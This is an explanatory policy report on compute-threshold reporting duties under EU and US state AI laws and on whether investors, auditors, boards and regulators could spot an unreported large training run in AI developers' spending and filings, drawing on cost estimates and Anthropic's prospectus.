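# Investors, auditors and boards as observers of AI firms' compute spending

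## What must AI companies report about compute, and who else sees their spending?

The European Union and California use the amount of computation that goes into an AI model to decide which developers must report to the government, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Regulators under all of these laws depend heavily on what developers tell them, because nobody outside a company can easily count the computation behind a model. But training a large model also costs money, and shareholders, private investors, lenders, auditors, directors and securities regulators already watch that spending. Would they notice a large training run that a company left unreported, and do securities law and personal liability discourage companies from leaving one out? The answers depend first on what the reporting laws require, and the American laws require surprisingly little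 about computation itself.

### Compute and training runs

Compute is the computing capacity, bought or rented, that companies use to train and run AI models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, the computation that produces one model. During the run, software feeds text or other data through the model in batches and after each batch adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers estimate the total in advance by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate counts only the parameters the model uses on each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the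 total. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs around 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so 100,000 of them would take about five weeks to train the model in this example.

A single training run uses only part of a developer's compute. Other parts go to inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, and to the experiments researchers run before settling on a design. Research compute covers all development work: experiments, generating synthetic data (training material produced by other models), and training runs, whether or not the resulting models are released. The same chips can do all of this work, and a company can move them between jobs without buying more, so its total capacity does not directly show how large any single run was.

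Developers also split single training runs across several sites, accounts or legal entities, often for mundane reasons, such as a site with too little electricity. All the compute in a split run still counts towards the thresholds in the laws below, which are based on the compute used for the model, wherever the work took place. But a lender to one data centre, or the auditor of one subsidiary, may see only a fraction of the run.

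### The European duty to notify

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a plain duty to report compute. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that reaching it costs tens of millions of euros. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The notification must include information showing that the threshold has been or will be met, and the provider may also use it to argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

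The European Union explains the early deadline in Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Developers allocate compute before training starts, so they can know before a run ends whether it will cross the threshold. A company would struggle to claim that the total surprised it, and its internal plan for allocating the chips would be evidence of what it knew. Under Recital 111, the total also includes compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Separately, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the compute they used, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

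Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power has applied since August 2026. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, so a developer that never released a model might argue that it had nothing to notify. Recital 112 suggests otherwise, since it treats the duty as applying while training is still going on, but a developer could still make the argument.

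### What the American states require

State laws in the US use compute differently. It decides who must comply, and then it drops out of the paperwork.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model and has used or "intends to use" that much compute. A company can therefore qualify when it starts a training run, based on how much compute it plans to use. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

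Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. None of these documents has to contain a FLOP figure. The transparency report covers such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments.

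California does not require companies to report training runs, so a company could train a model above 10^26 FLOP without telling the state. It would break the law only by later omissions, such as leaving the model out of its framework or failing to submit a quarterly summary. A smaller developer that kept the model in-house might have no obligations to the state unless an incident occurred. Large developers face a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The state Attorney General enforces the penalty.

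New York copied most of this, including the 10^26 threshold and the revenue test, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The act defines a "person" broadly enough to include a group of persons acting in concert. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

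New York's main addition is a disclosure statement, without which a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must name the company, its offices, its contacts and its owners. For a privately held developer, that means everyone with a stake of 5% or more, so the office will learn who many of the main investors are. The Act does not require the statement to include compute, but it lets the office prescribe the contents, so the office could add a compute figure. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, as $1,000 a day. The office must also publish the names of the companies that have filed, but an investor could use that list only to confirm that a company had done so.

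Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely tracks the other two states' definitions and thresholds, so the threshold is again 10^26 operations. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes fines on the same scale as New York's, enforced only by the Attorney General, and an annual independent compliance audit from 2028. People who worked on a run are better placed than any accountant to know that it happened, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes confidential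 reporting channels for staff who raise safety concerns. California has comparable provisions.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is a fraction of what a training run at even the lower European threshold costs. If fear of consequences keeps a large developer honest under state law, it must be mostly fear of consequences other than the fine.

### The repealed federal rule and the bills in Congress

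The United States once had a federal requirement to report compute. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial readiness. It required companies to tell the federal government about current and planned training runs using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report who held the finished model and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had, so the government could check developers' reports against a second source. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished them. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

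Congress had not replaced it by the start of December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe bills still under negotiation and an interim Commerce export-control rule of November 16 aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects them to press for rules on frontier models but warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing uncertain.

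The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July that keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a financial test. It defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" over the preceding 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The expenditures count whether the company expenses them immediately or spreads them over several years as an asset, so its accounting method would not affect whether the bill covers it. Large developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

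As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations of the same kind, and its declared targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that her November 19 outline would displace only the less protective state laws. No bill text had followed by late November.

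Other draft bills also set thresholds in dollars. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems whose training uses more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, if the operator also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. It would require operators to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, but not the training run itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated its own bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind that bill would cover developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly spending on AI research above $1 billion. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions another draft in the Senate, from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

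If Congress passed a spending test, people who read company accounts would matter more, because they could see whether a company was near the threshold. This would still take some work, because ordinary accounts have no line for "AI-related development expenditures" and a company would have to compile the figure specially.

### Evasion and lawful avoidance

A company can often stay outside these laws legally. It may stop a training run at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, stay under the revenue test, or keep a model out of New York, since the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state. Knowing evasion means deliberately breaking a reporting duty that the company knows applies to it, for example by withholding the European notification after its own engineers have counted 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Other cases are honest disputes over what to count. California exempts statements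 that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the EU lets a provider contest its classification openly, so a company that disagrees has little excuse for staying silent. Someone who sees only the accounts may be unable to tell a lawful run from an unlawfully hidden one, because the difference depends on what the company knew and whom it told.

### The people who already watch the money

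None of the financial observers has the job of enforcing AI law. New York's new office is part of a financial regulator, but its task under the RAISE Act is to receive safety reports from AI developers. The Act gives shareholders no right to sue over a violation, and it doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage. Duties under other laws still apply, so an investor who lost money over a hidden run would have to rely on securities or corporate law. Investors and lenders have also often signed confidentiality agreements, and their loyalty is to the people whose money they manage.

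The table summarizes the general rules in the United States. It uses Delaware law for shareholders and directors because many large AI developers are incorporated there.

| Observer | What it may demand to see | To whom it owes its duty |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | Published filings; with a proper purpose, core corporate records such as board minutes | Generally nobody but themselves; fund managers owe duties to their clients |
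| Private investors | Whatever the company agrees to show during due diligence (the investigation before they commit money); afterwards, the information their contract grants, often accounts and budgets | The people whose money they invest |
| Lenders | Financial statements, proof that the borrower is keeping the loan's conditions, and often access to the assets that secure the loan | Their own owners and funders |
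| Auditor | Any records and explanations it needs to judge whether the accounts are fairly stated | The company's audit committee, which hires it, and the investors who rely on its opinion |
| Board of directors | Any company record reasonably related to a director's role, including compute plans | The corporation and its shareholders |
| Securities regulator (the Securities and Exchange Commission) | Filings from listed companies; in a formal investigation, documents and testimony by subpoena, from private companies too | The public, under a mandate to protect investors and keep markets fair |

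## Is a training run large enough to show in a company's spending?

People who study how to verify AI agreements often assume that financial records will reveal a large training run. A run needs thousands of expensive chips, and banks and suppliers keep records of the payments. Most of this work concerns treaties between states. A state could use its own institutions to hide a project, so the work doesn't apply directly to companies with shareholders and auditors. In both cases, whether a run shows up depends largely on how its cost compares with its developer's other spending.

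### What verification researchers expect from financial records

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists financial intelligence among ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, monitor payments to known chipmakers, and compare the results with customs records. The proposal is modelled on the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. In the early 2010s, one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. Wasil and his co-authors accept that an evader could disguise payments, and they recommend combining several methods because none is foolproof. The bribery case is also an imperfect precedent,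 because AI companies routinely buy chips for legitimate reasons, so a purchase is less suspicious than a bribe.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect less from financial records in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Their six main approaches include monitoring devices attached to chips, whistleblower programmes and the work of intelligence agencies. They list financial audits only among 15 supplementary checks, which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to get around. An auditor could check whether an organisation's cash flows add up, but the organisation could forge its documents. Forgery is harder when staff can report it. They also suggest asking whether an organisation's claimed activities make sense. For example, a major AI company that said it had spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations would look suspicious. This check works less well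 when the cover story is ordinary AI research, which everyone expects an AI company to do.

Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that intelligence agencies could use financial records to spot chip rentals or hiring at organisations they already watch. But he cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 FLOP. He considers computing on that scale effectively undetectable and expects larger experiments to be more visible. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10,000 times larger, so it should be much easier to find than one of these small experiments, though not necessarily easy to find in the accounts of a company that runs them all year.

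The most confident claim about spending is in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which studies whether developers could escape regulation by spreading a run over many small sites. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $31 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, $441 million for one the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25), and $3.8 billion for 10^26. In an appendix on intelligence gathering, Rahman writes that buying on this scale is "easily detectable when done by private entities in market economies", but supports this only with an analogy to the detection of money laundering and cites no evidence. The appendix also proposes that governments audit organisations they suspect of undisclosed purchases.

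The cost figures are easy to reproduce. Rahman multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 to cover the rest of each server, then by 1.23 for the equipment that connects servers into a cluster. The largest case uses 4,706 sites with 16 H100 chips each, or 75,296 chips. At $25,000 each, the chips cost about $1.9 billion, and the total is about $3.8 billion with the rest of the servers and the connecting equipment.

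The assumptions behind them are unusual, however. The developer buys all its hardware for this purpose alone, limits each site to the equivalent of 16 H100s, and connects the sites at 100 megabits a second, slower than the average American household's download speed. The limit on site size comes from a proposed treaty; laws in Europe and the American states do not restrict it. The developer also has up to two years to finish. Rahman calculates that, under current conditions, a run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a later run on better hardware would overtake it. Fitting the same work into that time would take at least five times as many chips.

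Much about the technology is also uncertain. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the 10^26 in Rahman's top case, and Rahman warns that the precise figures beyond 10^26 are very uncertain. The $3.8 billion is an estimate of what a newcomer would pay to build a hidden network from nothing under a strict treaty. An established developer could train a model of the same size on chips it already has, at a very different cost.

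### Turning FLOP into dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, use a simple formula to estimate what a run costs:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations one chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice, which is less than one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the part in brackets gives the operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by this figure gives the number of chip-hours, and the last term is the price of using one chip for one hour.

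Denain and Wu base their estimates on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with the same peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second but slower memory and connections. At 25% utilisation, one chip performs 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600, or about 8.9 × 10^17, operations an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 112 million chip-hours, or around 52,000 chips running for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $225 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as many chip-hours and costs about $22.5 million, roughly in line with the European Commission's estimate of tens of millions of euros.

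The result is sensitive to utilisation and price. Denain and Wu give plausible ranges of 15% to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price. Newer chips and less precise arithmetic also reduce the number of chip-hours needed. The table shows how the cost of a 10^26 run changes.

| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| H800, 25% utilisation, $2 an hour | 112 million | $225 million |
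| H800, 35% utilisation, $1.50 an hour | 80 million | $120 million |
| H800, 15% utilisation, $3 an hour | 187 million | $562 million |
| H800 using faster 8-bit arithmetic, 25% utilisation, $2 an hour | 73 million | $147 million |
| Nvidia GB200, 25% utilisation, $2 an hour | 49 million | $99 million |

The GB200 row uses the peak speed that Rahman lists, about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second for each chip. The cost in that row is probably too low, because newer chips usually rent for more. The saving would disappear at about $4.55 an hour. The H100 also does better than the H800 in practice. The run would cost around $140 million on H100s at the 4 × 10^14 operations a second used in the earlier example (about 40% utilisation).

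Some stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, are much less efficient than others. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from how they score, so the chips spend much of their time generating text. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for it in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a tenth of the operations in a 10^26 run went to reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the total cost would rise from $225 million to about $315 million.

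Cost is therefore a poor guide to whether a run crossed a compute threshold. Suppose an investor learned that a company had spent $250 million on the compute for one run. Under the H800 assumptions in the table, that could be anything from 4.4 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the investor could not tell which side of the American threshold the run was on, although the company's engineers would know exactly.

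### How much research compute goes to final runs

Epoch AI had already estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on research compute. This let Denain and Wu compare the cost of final runs with total research compute spending at those companies too.

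They matched about a year of each company's reported spending with the models it released over a period starting one quarter later, because developers pay for training some months before a release. They estimated the FLOP in each model's final run, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted the totals into dollars with the formula above. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and, where a company had disclosed too little, the size of the run.

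Final training runs accounted for about $480 million of OpenAI's research compute spending (9.6%), $32 million of MiniMax's (22.6%) and $27 million of Z.ai's (12.3%). Each figure covers all the models the company released in the period, so any single run was a smaller share.

The percentages are rough. A large part of MiniMax's total depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this understates the true share because the total still includes the company's research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending leaves out the hardware it owns. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because they tend to keep chips busier than experiments do. Even so, all three companies,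 which differ greatly in size, spent most of the money on things other than final runs.

A hidden training run would be hard to find even for an observer who knew a company's exact research compute budget and the cost of every released model. The rest of the budget also pays for training models that the company never releases. At OpenAI in 2024, this remainder was about $4.5 billion, enough for 20 runs at $225 million each, and nearly all of it would have an innocent explanation.

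### One run in a large budget and a small one

Budgets have grown since then. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A $225 million run would be about 2.5% of that, and a run at the European threshold would be about 0.25%. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal work, and the $225 million run would be at most 3.8% of that. Under the most expensive assumptions in the earlier table, the same run would cost $562 million, or 6.3% of the half-year total.

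The bill is also rising so quickly that a normal figure is hard to determine. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the increase for the first nine months of the year at $14.4 billion, about 64 times the cost of the example run. An analyst who predicted $9.8 billion for the quarter and then saw $10 billion would have no reason to suspect a hidden run, because higher demand, higher chip prices or an early delivery could each explain the difference.

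A small developer is in a very different position. The table compares the two runs with the budgets above. The Anthropic figure covers all compute and infrastructure for six months, while the others cover research compute for about a year.

| Company | Spending | Run of 10^25 FLOP ($22.5 million) | Run of 10^26 FLOP ($225 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 0.25% | 2.5% |
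| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.45% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 10% | 104% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 16% | 160% |

With budgets like these, neither MiniMax nor Z.ai could have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP without finding more money, and whoever supplied it would have asked what it was for. A run of 10^25 FLOP would have been possible but hard to overlook, because it would have cost nearly as much as all the final runs for Z.ai's released models combined. A director or investor who saw the monthly compute bills would probably have asked about it, but an outsider with only annual figures might not have.

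A training run at the American laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP would show least in the spending of the companies most able to carry it out. Financial observers have a better chance of noticing a run at the lower European threshold, because a small developer can afford one that is still large for its budget.

### Buying chips, reassigning chips and splitting a run

How visible a training run is in a company's spending depends as much on how the company obtains the chips as on the size of its budget. Suppose a developer bought 52,000 H100s to complete the 10^26 run in three months. At Rahman's prices, they would cost about $2.6 billion including servers and networking, more than ten times the $225 million cost of using similar chips for that long. The developer would also need buildings, electricity and staff, and probably a loan or new investors. Banks could flag the payments, as Wasil and colleagues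 suggest, and suppliers and lenders would know about the project from the start. Rahman's claim about detection is quite plausible for a company with little other AI business.

When a company reassigns chips it already has, its rent, electricity and other bills stay much the same whether the chips run experiments or train an unreported model. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, does not disclose how the company divides it. Banks and chipmakers would see nothing unusual, because the reassignment would involve no payment. The evidence would be in internal records showing which team used which chips and for how long.

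Other work still has to wait when a company reassigns chips. Anthropic says customer demand regularly exceeds its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. If it had taken $225 million of compute away from customers, it might have lost about $1.5 billion in revenue, around 9% of the total, and investors would surely have noticed. This is a rough upper estimate, because the company could have taken the chips from its least profitable customers. But a developer with billions of dollars of research compute could postpone some experiments instead and lose no revenue in the short term.

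Renting extra chips for one run falls somewhere in between. The cloud provider would know about the contract, but large developers routinely rent extra capacity. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic attributed much of its third-quarter operating loss to $5 billion of compute secured through short-term commitments. A $225 million rental would be less than a twentieth of that $5 billion.

Splitting a run across sites can add substantially to its cost. In the method Rahman models, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results at intervals over the internet. The copies diverge between these exchanges, so some of the work is wasted, and the waste grows with the number of sites. In Rahman's examples, two sites retain about 80% of a single cluster's efficiency, and 34 sites retain 37%. For a run of 10^25 FLOP over a 100-megabit connection, the hardware costs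 about three times as much as it would at a single site.

Faster connections reduce the extra cost. At one gigabit a second, the hardware for the same run costs about $13 million instead of $31 million. Links inside modern data centres are hundreds of times faster still, and a large developer can connect its sites with dedicated fibre. In an earlier study that Rahman discusses, Epoch AI considered it technically feasible to join 23 large data centres this way for a single run. The threefold increase is therefore a pessimistic figure for a company that splits a run among a few large sites of its own.

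If the cost tripled, the 10^26 run would come to about $675 million, or 7.5% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. That might prompt questions inside the company, but it would be small compared with the increase in the bill over a year. A split run at the European threshold would take up 31% of a year's research compute spending at Z.ai and 48% at MiniMax.

A run split among many small sites also needs more people to install and maintain the equipment. Any of them could report the run, which is partly why Rahman recommends programmes that pay whistleblowers. A large developer using a few of its existing data centres would need far fewer extra staff, and the staff already there would have less reason to think the work unusual.

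## What do company filings reveal about compute?

Companies keep their records of which team used which chips private, so outsiders have to rely on what companies publish. Until recently, the independent AI developers in the United States published almost nothing about their finances. In October 2026, Anthropic released the prospectus for its stock market listing, the first from a standalone developer of the most advanced models. The prospectus and the filings of Anthropic's suppliers give some detail about how much compute the company pays for and where it comes from, but very little about how the company uses it.

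### How compute appears in the accounts

American accounting rules treat compute differently depending on how a company obtains it. Suppose a company bought the cluster of 52,000 H100s described earlier for $2.6 billion. It would report the money as capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) and record the cluster as an asset on its balance sheet. It would then depreciate the cluster, spreading its cost over the years it expected to use the chips. Over five years, the charge would be $520 million a year, or $130 million a quarter. It would be the same whether the chips trained one model, ran thousands of small experiments or stood idle.

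The table shows how this compares with other ways of getting compute.

| Arrangement | What the accounts show after signing | What they show once the chips are in use |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Often a purchase commitment (a contractual promise to pay later) in the notes | Capital expenditure, then depreciation over several years |
| Leasing specific chips or a data centre | A note on leases that have not yet begun | An asset and a matching debt on the balance sheet, and a cost in each period |
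| Multi-year cloud contract | A purchase commitment, if the contract sets a minimum payment | An expense as the supplier makes the capacity available |
| Short-term rental | Usually nothing | An expense in the same quarter |

Rent and depreciation then go into one of a few expense lines, depending on how the chips were used. The cost of serving paying customers goes into cost of revenue, and the cost of experiments and training runs goes into research and development. Companies generally have to expense research costs as they incur them, so a finished model usually has no entry on the balance sheet, even if it cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Costs move between these lines when a company switches chips from serving customers to training, but not when it switches them between research projects.

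Listed companies also publish consolidated accounts, which combine the finances of the parent and all the subsidiaries it controls. A company that divided a run among its subsidiaries would still report the whole cost in the group's total, but nobody could pick it out of that total.

### What listed companies publish, and how often

A company listed in the US files an annual report with audited accounts and a shorter, unaudited report after each of the first three quarters. It must also announce certain important events within four business days. Its accounts must show its main expenses, its capital expenditure and its larger commitments, but no rule requires a separate line for compute. Under a new accounting standard, listed companies must break each main expense line into components such as staff pay and depreciation, starting with their annual reports for 2027. This will help slightly,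 because the depreciation listed under research and development will show roughly how much owned equipment researchers used. Rented compute, on which Anthropic mostly relies, has no category of its own.

The reports may also become less frequent. In September 2025, President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every three, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has been working on a rule that would let companies choose either schedule.

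Half-yearly reporting could hide large changes in compute spending, as Anthropic's figures show. The company spent $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which summarises reporting by Fortune. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months. Subtracting the known totals leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter and $9.9 billion for the third. With half-yearly reports, investors would have had to wait until early 2027 for any sign of the roughly 75% rise over the summer, and would then have seen it only within a six-month total. Even quarterly figures are coarse for detecting a training run, since 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month.

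### What Anthropic disclosed and what journalists estimated

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, 2026, published the document on October 26, and added third-quarter results on November 2. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share, with trading due to start on Nasdaq the next day. The 956 million shares the company itself was selling would raise about $79 billion before fees. Anthropic must now file regular reports, and its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027.

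Anthropic's prospectus gives the total cost of compute and infrastructure and the cost of revenue, but it does not list research compute separately. Tom's Hardware estimated research compute at $5.93 billion for the half-year by subtracting the cost of revenue and up to $640 million for free use of Claude from the $8.95 billion total. The actual figure could be noticeably lower, because the remainder includes the compute Anthropic's staff use when they work with Claude.

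Anthropic pools its chips across all its work, so it has no separate contracts or sites for training that it could easily report. According to UA.News, the company built software that distributes work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Only that software's records would show that a particular set of chips had been used for one model all summer.

Price changes make the spending figures even harder to interpret. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, $5 billion, was for compute bought under short-term commitments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic does not say how much more. If the price were double, the $5 billion would have bought only as much compute as $2.5 billion would at multi-year prices.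 Assuming the company bought little short-term capacity before July, it would then have bought about 31% more compute in the third quarter than in the second, while spending 76% more.

Such differences matter less over several years because spending grows so fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, traces Anthropic's compute spending from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. He puts OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

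### Commitments to suppliers

The prospectus is most detailed about future payments. The table follows Tom's Hardware's list of the largest deals but uses the higher Google figure from the November amendment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that figure. TPUs are AI chips designed by Google.

| Supplier | What it provides | Amount | Term |
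|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five-year leases |
| Google | TPUs | About $121.3 billion | To 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Amazon's own chips | At least $110 billion | To 2036 |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity with Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | To 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
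| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD chips | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First deliveries in 2027 |

Some of these amounts are minimums that Anthropic owes even if it never uses the capacity, and others are maximums that it can avoid. For example, once its initial terms with SpaceX end in early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Adding these amounts together therefore gives a total with no clear meaning. The October prospectus left the company's own total blank, and several news organisations tried to supply one. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that MarketWatch's figure of up to $807 billion combines contracts on different terms and did not come from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* gives a smaller total from Bloomberg.

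| Total | Who calculated or reported it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Bloomberg, cited by Hindustan Times | Agreements signed since the end of 2025 |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, cited by IBTimes UK | Expected spending over a decade, from the confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, cited by UA.News | The $417 billion plus TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Its own sum of the deals named in the October prospectus |
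| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's November amendment, cited by Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after September 30 |

The last figure is the best single number for an outsider, because it is the only one Anthropic published as a complete total. The company says "substantially all" of it relates to compute and infrastructure.

The payment dates are more informative than the total. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half of the $895.4 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic was spending around $39 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so the commitments suggest that the bill will rise by at least three-quarters within a year, unless suppliers deliver late. The commitments are a better guide to the company's future capacity than its past expenses are. An investor could learn from them that a much larger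 training run would soon be possible, but not whether Anthropic planned one.

### Hong Kong prospectuses and the large technology companies

In their Hong Kong prospectuses, MiniMax and Z.ai, both much smaller than Anthropic, listed research compute separately from the compute that served their customers. Anthropic left out this breakdown, so anyone comparing its research compute with its final training runs, as Epoch AI did for other companies, would have to start from Tom's Hardware's estimate.

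But neither company broke down its research compute by model, and the prospectuses covered periods that had ended months before publication. Hong Kong requires listed companies to report only twice a year, which leaves longer gaps between figures than current US rules do.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish less about AI compute than either of the Chinese companies, even though they spend far more. Investors usually follow capital expenditure, which combines land, buildings and many kinds of equipment. Amazon's also includes warehouses for its shops. Executives sometimes add detail when they discuss results with analysts. Alphabet, for example, has said that roughly 60% of its capital expenditure goes on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment, but those servers run Google's search engine and YouTube as well as AI.

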